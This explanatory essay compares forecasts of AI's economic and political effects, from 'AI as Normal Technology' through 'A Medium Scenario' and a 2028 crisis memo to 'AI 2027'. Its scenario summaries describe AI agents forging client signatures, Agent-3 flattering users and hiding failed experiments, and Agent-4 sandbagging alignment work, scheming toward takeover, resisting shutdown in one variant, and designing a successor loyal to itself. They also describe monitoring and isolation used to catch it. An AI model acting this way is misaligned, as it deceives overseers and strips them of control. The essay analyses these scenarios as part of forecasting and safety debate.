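The Epic case and the history of electrification come from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, though readers often take the essay as a prediction that AI will not matter much.

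"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of better AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own speed limit. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they could gather experience on real roads only as fast as safety allowed, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI may have to learn it in each workplace separately. Good test results don't remove these limits. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates in the American bar exam, but the exam rewards remembering the law, which is not what lawyers spend their days doing.

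Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing availability with use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The future the essay describes could be low in 2035 and medium in 2060, without any sudden event in between. A government that planned for a permanently low future would neglect decades of retraining, while one that expected the layoffs in 2028 would spend its money too early. The essay's authors consider this future the median outcome, but they give no probabilities for it.

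In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team replies that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overcome these limits. Whether that is right depends on what is holding AI back, because faster research would help much more with a lack of ideas than with the time needed to test a drug on patients or win a hospital's trust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the second kind of obstacle, but concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does come to improve itself. A participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. It is debatable whether today's agents meet that test.

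### Where the two camps agree

At a workshop in July 2025, the two groups looked for a strong disagreement about the near future and were surprised not to find one. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) set out eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists (AGI in roughly the AI Futures Project's strict sense). If somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the world will be far from normal. Most existing AI tests will probably soon be too easy to be informative. Even so, AI might still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade. AI will matter at least as much as the internet has.

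The other six are about what to do. Nobody has solved alignment. AI should not control critical systems on its own. Developers should be open about their safety measures and accept independent audits, and governments need staff who can follow the technology. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good. Rapid, secret self-improvement would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

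The groups still disagree about the longer term. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The agreement counts against a permanently low future, since people with such different views all expect AI's effects to be at least as large as the internet's. It doesn't settle when those effects will arrive. Kapoor and colleagues also thought that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did when they wrote, with people still doing most jobs, which would be compatible with a low future at that date.

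### Is at least a medium future nearly certain?

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues were bolder, calling at least a medium future "nearly certain" within five to ten years, or by 2035 at the latest. Evidence from 2026 supports their view of how fast AI is spreading, but offers much less support for their view of how much difference it makes.

American employers are adopting AI steadily. The Census Bureau regularly asks them whether they used it in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes was 17.3 per cent in November 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, and 19.8 per cent in early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It reached about 22 per cent in July and 24.6 per cent in early October. The next figure, 24.2 per cent, is hard to compare with these because a presidential order had made the bureau replace "Artificial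 Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent in the same round, though nobody has shown that the new name was the cause.

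Other surveys give much higher figures because they count differently. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) compares three figures from the end of 2025. The Census figure was about 18 per cent of firms, counting a ten-person landscaping company the same as a large bank. A survey of workers found that 41 per cent used generative AI for their jobs. A third survey, which gave more weight to firms with more staff, found 78 per cent.

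Adoption rates don't measure how much AI changes a business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, found that 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey (August 2026), found that 37 per cent of firms reported some effect on operating profit.

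Young workers may be feeling AI's effects first. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), an update of their earlier Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimate that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This is consistent with what small businesses report in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), where firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. Executives who count only dismissals would miss this, as would governments that wait for mass layoffs before acting.

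The revenue of AI companies is the strongest evidence for the claim. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculated that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Growth has since become less even. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent in the third quarter, after more than 140 per cent in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's annual rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile account that may not relay the report correctly.

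AI revenue also comes from few customers. Inc. Russia reports that about 1 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's sample supply 80 per cent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from that sample. The median business spends about $16 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1 per cent is $10,200. This pattern suggests that AI is transforming some technology and finance companies, but it is weak evidence about insurers in general, let alone hospitals or builders.

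AI has to be capable enough, cheap enough, adopted and permitted to change most workplaces, which is an argument against being nearly certain that it will. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that all four will happen must be almost 99 per cent sure of each, on average, given the others (0.987⁴ ≈ 0.95). But AI can also have large effects outside workplaces. A criminal can use an open model without permission, and a lonely teenager can use AI without any company reorganising its work, so a medium future could arrive while business surveys show little change.

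"Nearly certain" still seems too strong for 2035. If there is a one-in-five chance that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace and that AI's effects would still be small after a decade at that pace, the chance of at least a medium future by then is at most 80 per cent. The claim would be much easier to defend if it allowed 30 years instead of ten, because Narayanan and Kapoor would probably then accept it.

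## Medium futures, in which AI changes much without superintelligence

In *A Medium Scenario*, the story that gave low, medium and high futures their names, unemployment in the United States reaches 25 per cent, a technology company defies a court during a presidential election, and people almost stop having children. All this happens without any AI trying to take over. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues tell the story season by season from summer 2025 to the end of 2029, then describe 2035. They give real companies joke names: ShutAI is plainly OpenAI, Misanthropic is Anthropic, and xRiskAI is Elon Musk's xAI.

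### Agents that take the first job

In the story, ShutAI starts selling businesses an agent called Daisy in autumn 2025 for hundreds of dollars a month. Daisy does in a few minutes what takes an employee a couple of hours, though someone still has to check the result. That winter, developers train agents to keep notes for themselves, which lets them work on projects too long to take in at once. By summer 2026 agents are about as reliable as people. In spring 2027 ShutAI releases Daisy-3, a "drop-in worker" that can take over most office jobs without anyone reorganising the work around it.

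Employers respond mainly by cutting hiring. By autumn 2026 they hire less than a third as many office workers as before, and by summer 2027 almost none. Most managers keep their existing staff, because mass dismissals would look bad at a company that is doing better than ever. Reported unemployment reaches 6 per cent in winter 2026–27, which in the scenario is high enough to ruin many lives but too low to make politicians act. A couple of states set up job placement programmes.

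The threat here is that young people never get a first job. In the imagined layoffs of 2028, by contrast, people lost their jobs too fast for unemployment insurance to cope. That insurance pays people who have lost a job, so a government that prepared only for sudden layoffs, by expanding it, could leave graduates who have never had a job with nothing.

A second threat comes from the obvious advice to learn a trade, which works for one displaced clerk but can fail when millions follow it. By autumn 2027 almost every trade school in America is full. When the students graduate, there will be far too many electricians and plumbers, and their pay will fall even if AI stops improving. xRiskAI also announces a humanoid robot that could do most manual jobs within a year or two.

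The story also includes a small scandal at a law firm, where AI agents that have trouble reaching clients for authorisation forge their electronic signatures. The agents' notes describe the forgery as illegal and include the assumption that nobody would care. Only AI safety researchers do. An AI far too weak to seize power can still do harm if people trust it with legal documents.

### A network that makes its own videos

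In winter 2025–26 ShutAI launches OpenConnection, a social network on which AI generates most of the content. OpenConnection makes new videos and learns from each user's reactions what to make next, while an ordinary network can only choose among videos that people have uploaded. When members of a group join, they supply data that makes the network more attractive to the rest of the group, so one group after another moves over. By May 2026 nearly one in six teenagers uses OpenConnection or an imitation, and they spend about 15 per cent more time on social media than other teenagers.

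In 2027 ShutAI adds avatars, which are artificial friends and partners with a lasting personality and memory. By that summer teenagers spend 55 per cent more time on social media than before OpenConnection, and young adults 35 per cent more. Among people aged 25 to 30, 46 per cent have no close human friends. The hiring freeze contributes to this, because unemployed people in their twenties are free all day. Someone who studied unemployment and social media separately could easily miss the connection.

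Another threat, besides loneliness, is the political power of a company that decides what most people see. The Chinese government recognises this power early, and in autumn 2026 it orders China's social networks to generate content that favours the state. In the American election of 2028, J. D. Vance's campaign buys advertisements on OpenConnection at a very favourable price. The network adapts them to the worries of individual swing voters, and they work alarmingly well. His Democratic opponent tries the same kind of advertising, but for no clear reason it has no effect. A judge then orders ShutAI to give both campaigns equal access, and the company's head ignores the ruling at the suggestion of Vance and President Trump.

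Vance wins, but the advertisements may not have decided the election, because he also promised a basic income and the government sent every adult a cheque in mid-October. The threat remains even if the advertisements changed few votes, because it depends on a company that can favour one side and a government unwilling to enforce the law against it.

### Cheques, robots and a basic income

Reported unemployment passes 10 per cent in January 2028, and public demand for a universal basic income becomes hard to resist. Trump sends every adult $2,000 instead, and quietly rejects a plan to redistribute 20 per cent of the profits of AGI and robotics companies. Three more cheques follow before the election.

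In December 2028 xRiskAI releases the first reliable general-purpose humanoid robot. The company has trained the robot's software in simulations and then let several hundred robots practise in warehouses. It pools what they learn at least once a day, so when one robot masters a movement, the others can soon do it too. In February 2029, with unemployment at 15 per cent, Vance signs a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult. By early autumn a robot often costs less to rent than the worker it replaces. Unemployment reaches 25 per cent by the end of the year, having risen ten points in the robots' first year, about as much as in the previous two years together.

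The threat at this stage is dependence. Millions of people now live on a payment that Congress can cut, and they can no longer put pressure on anyone by going on strike. The government funds the payment by printing money and by raising taxes on companies and capital gains, though it exempts AI companies. The economy is growing by 20 per cent a year, so if Congress left the payment at $1,000, it would halve relative to the economy in under four years.

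According to the paper, the head of a technology company is unlikely to stage a coup, because the most powerful company heads already get most of what they want from the government, which still has the nuclear weapons and stealth fighters. This is only partly reassuring, since the president who commands those weapons owes his election partly to one of the companies.

### A comfortable society with few children

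By 2035 ordinary Americans live reasonably comfortable lives. A third still have a job in name, but perhaps only about one American in 15 does anything that is arguably real work. Most people spend their days on OpenConnection. Robot-run laboratories test huge numbers of drugs, medical research moves three times as fast as in the mid-2020s, and cures for most cancers seem likely within a decade. Terrorists have used AI in a few attacks, but the worst result was a two-day blackout over an area the size of Nevada, and no engineered disease has killed more than a handful of people.

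The scenario's explanation for this mild record is that the models are too weak to design a serious biological weapon but good enough at programming to defend computers. The claim about weapons is hard to reconcile with the scenario's laboratories, because equipment and software that can triple the speed of medical research would presumably also help someone make a disease worse. The scenario also describes the outcome as extraordinary luck that might have been inevitable, so a planner should not treat it as a forecast.

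According to the 2035 scenario, the real loss is that people have stopped attempting anything difficult. The story opens with the last two astronauts leaving the moon in 1972, when further exploration seemed certain to follow. Whether a comfortable, idle society is a catastrophe depends on what one values, and many people in the story have evidently chosen it.

Readers mostly disputed the birth rate. In the story women have an average of about 0.1 children, so each generation would be roughly a twentieth the size of the one before. One commenter replied that with a basic income and robot nannies, a single religious group or subculture that wanted children would be enough to restart growth. If 1 per cent of Americans doubled their numbers every generation, and their children kept to their parents' ways, they would equal the country's present population after about seven generations. Another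 commenter expected births to rise, since people would have the time and money for a family. He worried that a much larger population would depend on AI to distribute its food, and that a small fault could then cause a famine.

According to the reply, the story was not meant to describe extinction, but if the rest of it happened, there would be about a 70 per cent chance of a population crash far worse than current predictions. The reasons given are that teenagers already spend nearly five hours a day on social media, and that artificial partners would satisfy many of the impulses that lead people to start families. The reply also includes the caveat that everything depends on how addictive the network becomes. Both sides could be right, if births collapse for a few decades and the descendants of those who resisted OpenConnection then repopulate the country. The famine is a useful addition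 in either case, because a reader of the story found a threat that had not been written into it.

### Why the AI stops at clever

All this remains a medium future because of one premise, that an AI's reliability, the length of task it can complete and its intelligence are separate things. Intelligence here means the ability to solve difficult and unfamiliar problems. Developers have more or less solved reliability and task length by spring 2027, but intelligence hardly improves after that. About 4 per cent of people are still smarter than ShutAI's best internal model, even when it runs on a lot of computing power. That model can do most office jobs but is poor at AI research, so it cannot do much to speed up its own development.

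The first of several reasons given is that an easy source of progress has run out. In 2024 developers began training models to reason step by step before answering, which brought large gains for little computing power, but in the story the boost is temporary. That supports a slowdown, but a lasting ceiling also requires that nobody makes a comparable discovery in the following ten years, while several companies spend enormous sums looking for one.

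AI may also fall short of superintelligence because human intelligence varies more widely than most people suspected, which makes the distance from a typical person to a brilliant one very large. That would only make AI take longer to cover the distance, though. Commercial pressure also matters, since customers who want an agent for ordinary jobs don't need a genius. But some of the most valuable jobs do require one, so companies keep trying to build one.

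In the scenario, AI falls short of superintelligence mainly because high intelligence takes far more computing power than anyone can supply. The authors suggest that human geniuses may already be close to the greatest intelligence that a system on the scale of a human brain can support. One commenter thought that the scenario described the limits of language models and that some other kind of AI might still reach superintelligence. The authors replied that researchers in the story try other kinds and run into the same limit on computing power. They called this "plausible but far from certain".

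A data centre can be much larger than a brain, so the argument works only if the resources needed for further intelligence rise very steeply. Human intelligence seems to count against this. A great physicist's brain is about the same size as a clever accountant's and uses about as much energy, so the gap between them does not seem to come from a vast difference in hardware. Another commenter asked whether humans make their discoveries with souls that compute far more than their brains, and why nobody in the story builds an artificial brain with many times more neurons.

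He also objected that science need not stop. If AI with encyclopaedic knowledge can run laboratories well enough to cure cancer, it could presumably go on to improve spacecraft, even after humans had lost interest. The story contains a partial answer, since work that needs knowledge and patience continues in it, and only work that needs exceptional insight, such as nanotechnology, stalls. But a company could run a million copies of a clever AI day and night, and it is unclear how many scientific problems would stay unsolved for long.

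AI progress since June 2025 has made an early ceiling harder to believe, but most of the threats don't depend on one. The hiring freeze, the addictive network and the election require only that AI becomes good enough for office work some years before superintelligence appears. If superintelligence arrived in 2032, everything up to the end of 2029 could still happen as described. Only the quiet society of 2035 and the claim that humanity will never reach the stars depend on the ceiling.

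### What an empty sky says about AI

The authors have another argument for a permanent ceiling, which they consider one of the strongest against predictions of superintelligence. The Milky Way has billions of rocky planets of roughly Earth's size on which water could be liquid, yet nobody has detected another civilisation. This puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox. Something must prevent nearly all planets from producing a species that spreads through the galaxy, and they find this easier to explain if there are obstacles both before and after humanity's present stage. In that case, humanity will probably develop as other species at its stage usually do. If they usually developed superintelligence, they would also have expanded across the galaxy, and we would have seen the results. So the usual outcome is probably something else, perhaps technology that keeps a species content at home.

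The argument assumes that life is not extraordinarily rare, but nobody knows how likely a suitable planet is to produce a species like ours. If the galaxy has ten billion suitable planets and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance, we should expect 0.01 such species, and the silence needs no further explanation.

Two moderate obstacles can together be as hard to pass as one extreme obstacle, since two successive one-in-a-million chances are as unlikely to both succeed as a single one-in-a-trillion chance. But the silence is evidence only about the combined odds, and gives no reason to think that the improbability is divided evenly between the past and the future.

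Some superintelligences might also never spread. A commenter suggested that they might destroy themselves and their surroundings, for instance through an experiment in fundamental physics. The authors doubted this, because a superintelligence should have better judgement than humans and would presumably not face the competition that makes human groups rush dangerous technologies. But it would face such competition if rival countries each built one. The silence would then be compatible with superintelligence, but it would be a bad sign, because it could mean that superintelligences tend to destroy themselves.

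Contentment is a weak explanation for both a permanent fall in births and a silent galaxy, because it would have to hold back nearly every group. For the galaxy to stay silent, this would have to be true in nearly every species for millions of years. The scenario allows for some people on Earth resisting OpenConnection, and a few such groups on a few planets might be enough to start an expansion. One commenter cited Project Daedalus, a design for an interstellar probe, as a reason to think travel between stars is possible without superintelligence.

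Suppose, in the argument's favour, that superintelligence always spreads visibly and nothing else does. Someone might start with a 50 per cent chance that a species like ours builds superintelligence, and a 50 per cent chance that such species are too rare for us to see any. The silence rules out the case in which they are common and build it, which leaves a 33 per cent chance of superintelligence. If the person was already 90 per cent sure that such species are too rare, the chance falls only to 47 per cent. (This ignores any evidence from our own existence about how common they are.) Both figures are far too high to justify planning for a permanent ceiling.

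### A crash in 2028

A second medium story has no such ceiling. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* is a fictional memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. The firm published it on 22 February 2026 and called it a scenario, not a prediction. James van Geelen, the firm's founder, developed it with the investor Alap Shah, who had supplied the question. By the memo's date, the best AI agents are "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", which comes close to superintelligence. The damage is economic, though, and no AI in the memo tries to take over. Even the shopping agents, which act without being asked, follow their users' preferences.

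The loop begins with a decision that makes sense for each company. A firm that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its costs fall, and AI companies use their new revenue to improve their products, which makes further dismissals possible. The dismissed workers spend less, so firms that sell to consumers earn less and cut costs in the same way. Citrini Research says the loop has "no natural brake" and calls the output "Ghost GDP", because it appears in the national accounts but never reaches most households.

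Companies that profit from customers' inertia also lose money. AI agents compare insurance prices for their users every year, so insurers lose the 15 to 20 per cent of premiums that came from customers who renewed without shopping around. The insurers in the invented timeline could therefore lose revenue to AI while using it to replace their staff.

The crisis then reaches the financial system by two routes. The first is lending by investment firms to software companies that are now losing customers. Some of the money came from life insurers that the same firms own, so when the loans fail in 2027, the losses threaten ordinary households' savings. The second is the $13 trillion mortgage market. A product manager who earned $180,000 now earns $45,000 driving for Uber, and she cannot keep up her mortgage payments for long. Her loan and others like it were good loans to careful borrowers who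 later lost their incomes, whereas many of the mortgages in the 2008 crisis were bad from the start.

The two stories have almost the same unemployment rate in the first half of 2028 and differ on nearly everything else:

| | Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues | Citrini Research |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 10% in January 2028 | 10.2% in June 2028 |
| What employers do | Stop hiring | Dismiss staff and buy more AI |
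| Stock market | Booms | Falls 38% from its peak in October 2026 |
| Economy | Grows by 20% a year in 2029 | In recession by the second quarter of 2027 |
| Government | Sends cheques from early 2028, then a basic income | Still debating payments in June 2028 |
| Limit on AI's intelligence | About the level of a clever person | None |

An unemployment forecast alone would therefore not tell a finance minister whether to expect a boom or a crash.

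### The day after publication

The memo appeared on a Sunday, and on the Monday the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Fortune (2026) reports van Geelen's claim that his own investments have gained more than 200 per cent since May 2023, which gave readers some reason to take the fiction seriously.

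The fall also had reported causes other than the memo. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, attributed it to a weekend tariff increase and investors' fear of AI competition, and did not mention the memo. Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* cited both AI and tariffs. Sosnick (2026), who follows the markets for the broker Interactive Brokers, noted that the index opened almost unchanged and rose briefly, although the memo had been online since the day before.

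The effect is easier to see in individual shares. American Express, which the memo describes as especially exposed, fell by 7.2 per cent, and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) linked this to research warning of mass unemployment. The same report attributed IBM's larger fall of 13.1 per cent to new coding tools from Anthropic. Blackstone and KKR, two investment firms in the memo, also dropped sharply, but *Stock Market Update*, a running commentary on Briefing.com, attributed the pressure on them to news from the previous week that a competitor was restricting withdrawals. The memo probably lowered the share prices of some of the companies it named, but there is little evidence that it moved the market as a whole.

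Shah had expected only a small reaction, according to Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*. His own forecast was also milder than the story, with AI perhaps cutting white-collar employment by 5 per cent over the next 18 months. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs, according to the memo, so that would add about 2.5 percentage points to unemployment if none of those who lost their jobs found other work.

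### Where the money goes

Economists mostly criticised the loop. Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, asked what happens to the income that workers lose. In the memo, labour's share of the economy falls from 56 to 46 per cent. The difference goes to the owners of capital, who spend some of it and save some, and their savings finance investment. Technology companies in the memo also spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres and other equipment. Albrecht objects that consumption has to collapse while investment booms, and that nobody reconciles the two. Of the $30 million that the firm cut from its payroll, for example, half goes to AI suppliers and half becomes profit or lower prices, so all of it reaches someone.

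In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen considered whether people might hoard their money as prices fall. He thought they would spend it, because rapid progress would bring extraordinary new things to buy. Brad DeLong, quoted in Josh Barro's newsletter Very Serious, said that turning a flood of good news into an economic disaster is a conjuring trick.

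Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports a longer rebuttal by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year before. That is weak evidence against the memo, in which advertisements do not fall sharply until the end of 2026. Citadel's better argument is that the price of computing power would act as the missing brake. Replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power, and its price would rise until some workers were cheaper than AI. But in the memo, an agent does the product manager's job for $200 a month, a seventy-fifth of her old salary. If that figure were realistic, computing would have to become 75 times more expensive before she was as cheap as the agent.

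These criticisms seem largely right about the loop but are less convincing about the mortgages. A shareholder who gains the income the product manager lost may spend it, but will not pay her mortgage. Falling prices do not help her much either, because her debt stays the same in dollars. Lichtenberg also mentions a precedent, the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. So the loop is incidental to the mortgage threat. The essential detail is that many well-paid borrowers lose their incomes within a few years, which can happen in a growing economy.

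Whether the defaults become a financial crisis then depends on governments and central banks. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that AI probably won't crash the economy and that we know how to deal with a crash if it does. Aberdeen Investments revised the memo's scenario to give it what the firm considered more coherent economics, and added it to its own list of scenarios as "AI eats all the jobs".

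### Threats that need no takeover

In both stories AI mostly does what its owners want. OpenConnection keeps people watching, Daisy-3 cuts costs, and the shopping agents find cheaper insurance. A safety test for hidden goals might catch the forged signatures at the law firm, but it would not flag these products. People who worry mainly about superintelligence could feel relieved by either world, and in *A Medium Scenario* they are relieved during the same winter that unemployment reaches 6 per cent.

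Medium stories also draw attention to institutions that depend on people continuing to earn wages. Mortgage lenders count on 30 years of salary. The American government raises most of its money from taxes on work, and in the memo its revenue is 12 per cent below projections by early 2028, just when more people need help. Unemployment insurance is designed for people who will find another job. None of this matters in a story about human extinction, so its author has no reason to examine it.

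The remedies differ as well. If the United States and China agreed to stop developing AI just short of superintelligence, and kept their word, their treaty would impose the same limit that Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues attribute to nature. It would still allow Daisy-3 and the robots.

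## High futures, in which superintelligence decides the outcome

*A Medium Scenario* stays medium because its best AI is poor at AI research. Most high scenarios remove that limit, so AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. *AI 2027* follows such a loop month by month until it produces superintelligence.

### When the loop speeds up

Whether such a loop accelerates depends on how much each new AI speeds up research and how much more research the next improvement takes. Suppose developers need 12 months to build the next generation of AI, and every generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation also takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the following ones arrive after 9 months, then about 7, then about 5. But if each takes three times as much, the waits grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27, even though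 AI does more and more of the work.

*AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up research with a "progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 1.5, a company using AI makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would make in a week and a half without it. Algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capable AI, account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which takes new chips and data centres, so a multiplier of m speeds up total progress only by a factor of about (m + 1)/2. A multiplier of 10, for example, makes total progress 5.5 times as fast. Even with a high multiplier, progress may not last. If human researchers would have reached hard limits after ten years, AI that works 100 times as fast will reach them in about five weeks.

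### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain focuses on building agents that are good at AI research because it expects them to keep it ahead of everyone else.

| Date in the story | Leading AI | Multiplier | Threat | In a medium future too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Terrorists or hackers misuse a capable model. | Yes |
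| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | A foreign government steals the model. | Yes |
| March–June 2027 | Agent-3 | 4, later 10 | People can no longer check the AI's work. | Yes, in some jobs |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | A country that fears losing the race starts a war. | Yes, if its leaders expect superintelligence |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | The AI sabotages research meant to control it. | Yes, but people have a better chance of stopping it |
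| From November 2027 | Agent-5 | Not stated | The AI takes control of governments and armies. | No |

Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. They use an insider's login to copy about 4 per cent of the model from each of 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. The theft gives DeepCent a valuable product, as it would in a medium future, but also a faster way to build the next model. DeepCent still has much less computing power than OpenBrain, and by August it works at only half OpenBrain's pace. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

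In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By June most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful to add. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so the company has the older Agent-2 help them. Agent-3 sometimes flatters its users and covers up failed experiments. It does both less often as training continues, but nobody can tell whether it has become more honest or just better at deceiving people. The forged signatures in *A Medium Scenario* show that this threat does not require anything close to superintelligence.

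Many events of a medium future also occur in *AI 2027*, but within months. In July OpenBrain sells a cheap version of Agent-3. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers, and a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend. According to a note in *AI 2027*, by October AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, while unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. At that pace, the mortgage defaults that worried Citrini Research would hardly have time to begin.

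By August the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, while officials in Beijing discuss action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. China, which is behind, also tries to negotiate an arms control treaty, without success. Such a war requires only that leaders believe a small lead in AI will soon be decisive. It could start even if they are wrong, so the threat also belongs in a medium future.

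Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it. It is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that monitor its internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. This evidence is not proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

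### A vote of six to four

In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' warning to the New York Times. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. The story has two endings, and the committee votes six to four in both.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice without ever breaking out of its data centre. It then warns the American military about terrifying Chinese weapons, while DeepCent's AI gives Beijing the same warning about America. Both countries put AI in charge of building robots and weapons. In 2029 they agree to replace their rival AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both peoples but serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030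 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

Much of this, including the robot economy and the fake treaty, is incidental to the threat. According to *AI 2027*, the events would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The essential details are that people let an AI they cannot check design its successor, and then make themselves dependent on that successor.

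In the "slowdown" ending, which *AI 2027* presents as a best guess at how humans might stay in control, the committee votes to reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in outside experts to question isolated copies about the same research. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. This makes it less capable, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70, but lets the researchers see what is wrong with it and train a better successor. An aligned superintelligence follows in April 2028.

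The happy outcome of the slowdown ending depends on Agent-4 accepting its shutdown. In a later variant, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Agent-4 resists, and two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. A planner who reads only the slowdown ending might assume that an off switch is enough to stop a dangerous AI.

The slowdown ending also includes a threat that is hard to see in the race ending. If the AI does obey people, those who give it orders could misuse it. To keep its lead, OpenBrain takes over its American competitors' computing power with the government's help, which raises its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials then controls the world's strongest AI. Some members fantasise about seizing power. One way would be to train the AI to be secretly loyal to them and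 to pass this loyalty on to every later model.

The committee's main defence is to let every member read the records of what the others ask the AI. The committee also gives both parties in the 2028 election equal access to the AI's campaign advice, partly because some members might otherwise go to the press. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power. Concentrated control is a threat in medium futures too, as OpenConnection's role in the same election shows, but a committee with a superintelligence might be impossible to remove.

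### What the authors claimed

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less, most of the probability can still lie after 2030. *AI 2027* therefore does not claim that superintelligence will probably arrive by the end of 2027.

The authors also expected the later parts of the scenario to be less reliable. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything, and they thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. They compared forecasting by the point in the scenario when the vote takes place to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

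### Three reasons to doubt the speed

Research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take computing power. If waiting for experiments took up a tenth of the original research time, an AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly could make research at most ten times as fast. Agent-4's multiplier of 50 would require waiting to take no more than 2 per cent of the original time.

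The authors reply that their multipliers already include the waiting, which is why the enormous workforce of Agent-3 copies at first only quadruples the speed. For multipliers above about 25, they assume that AI becomes far better than the best humans at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Their highest numbers therefore depend on an ability that nobody has been able to observe. They also say this kind of judgement is hard to train because the results of a choice take so long to appear, and they call the estimates highly uncertain.

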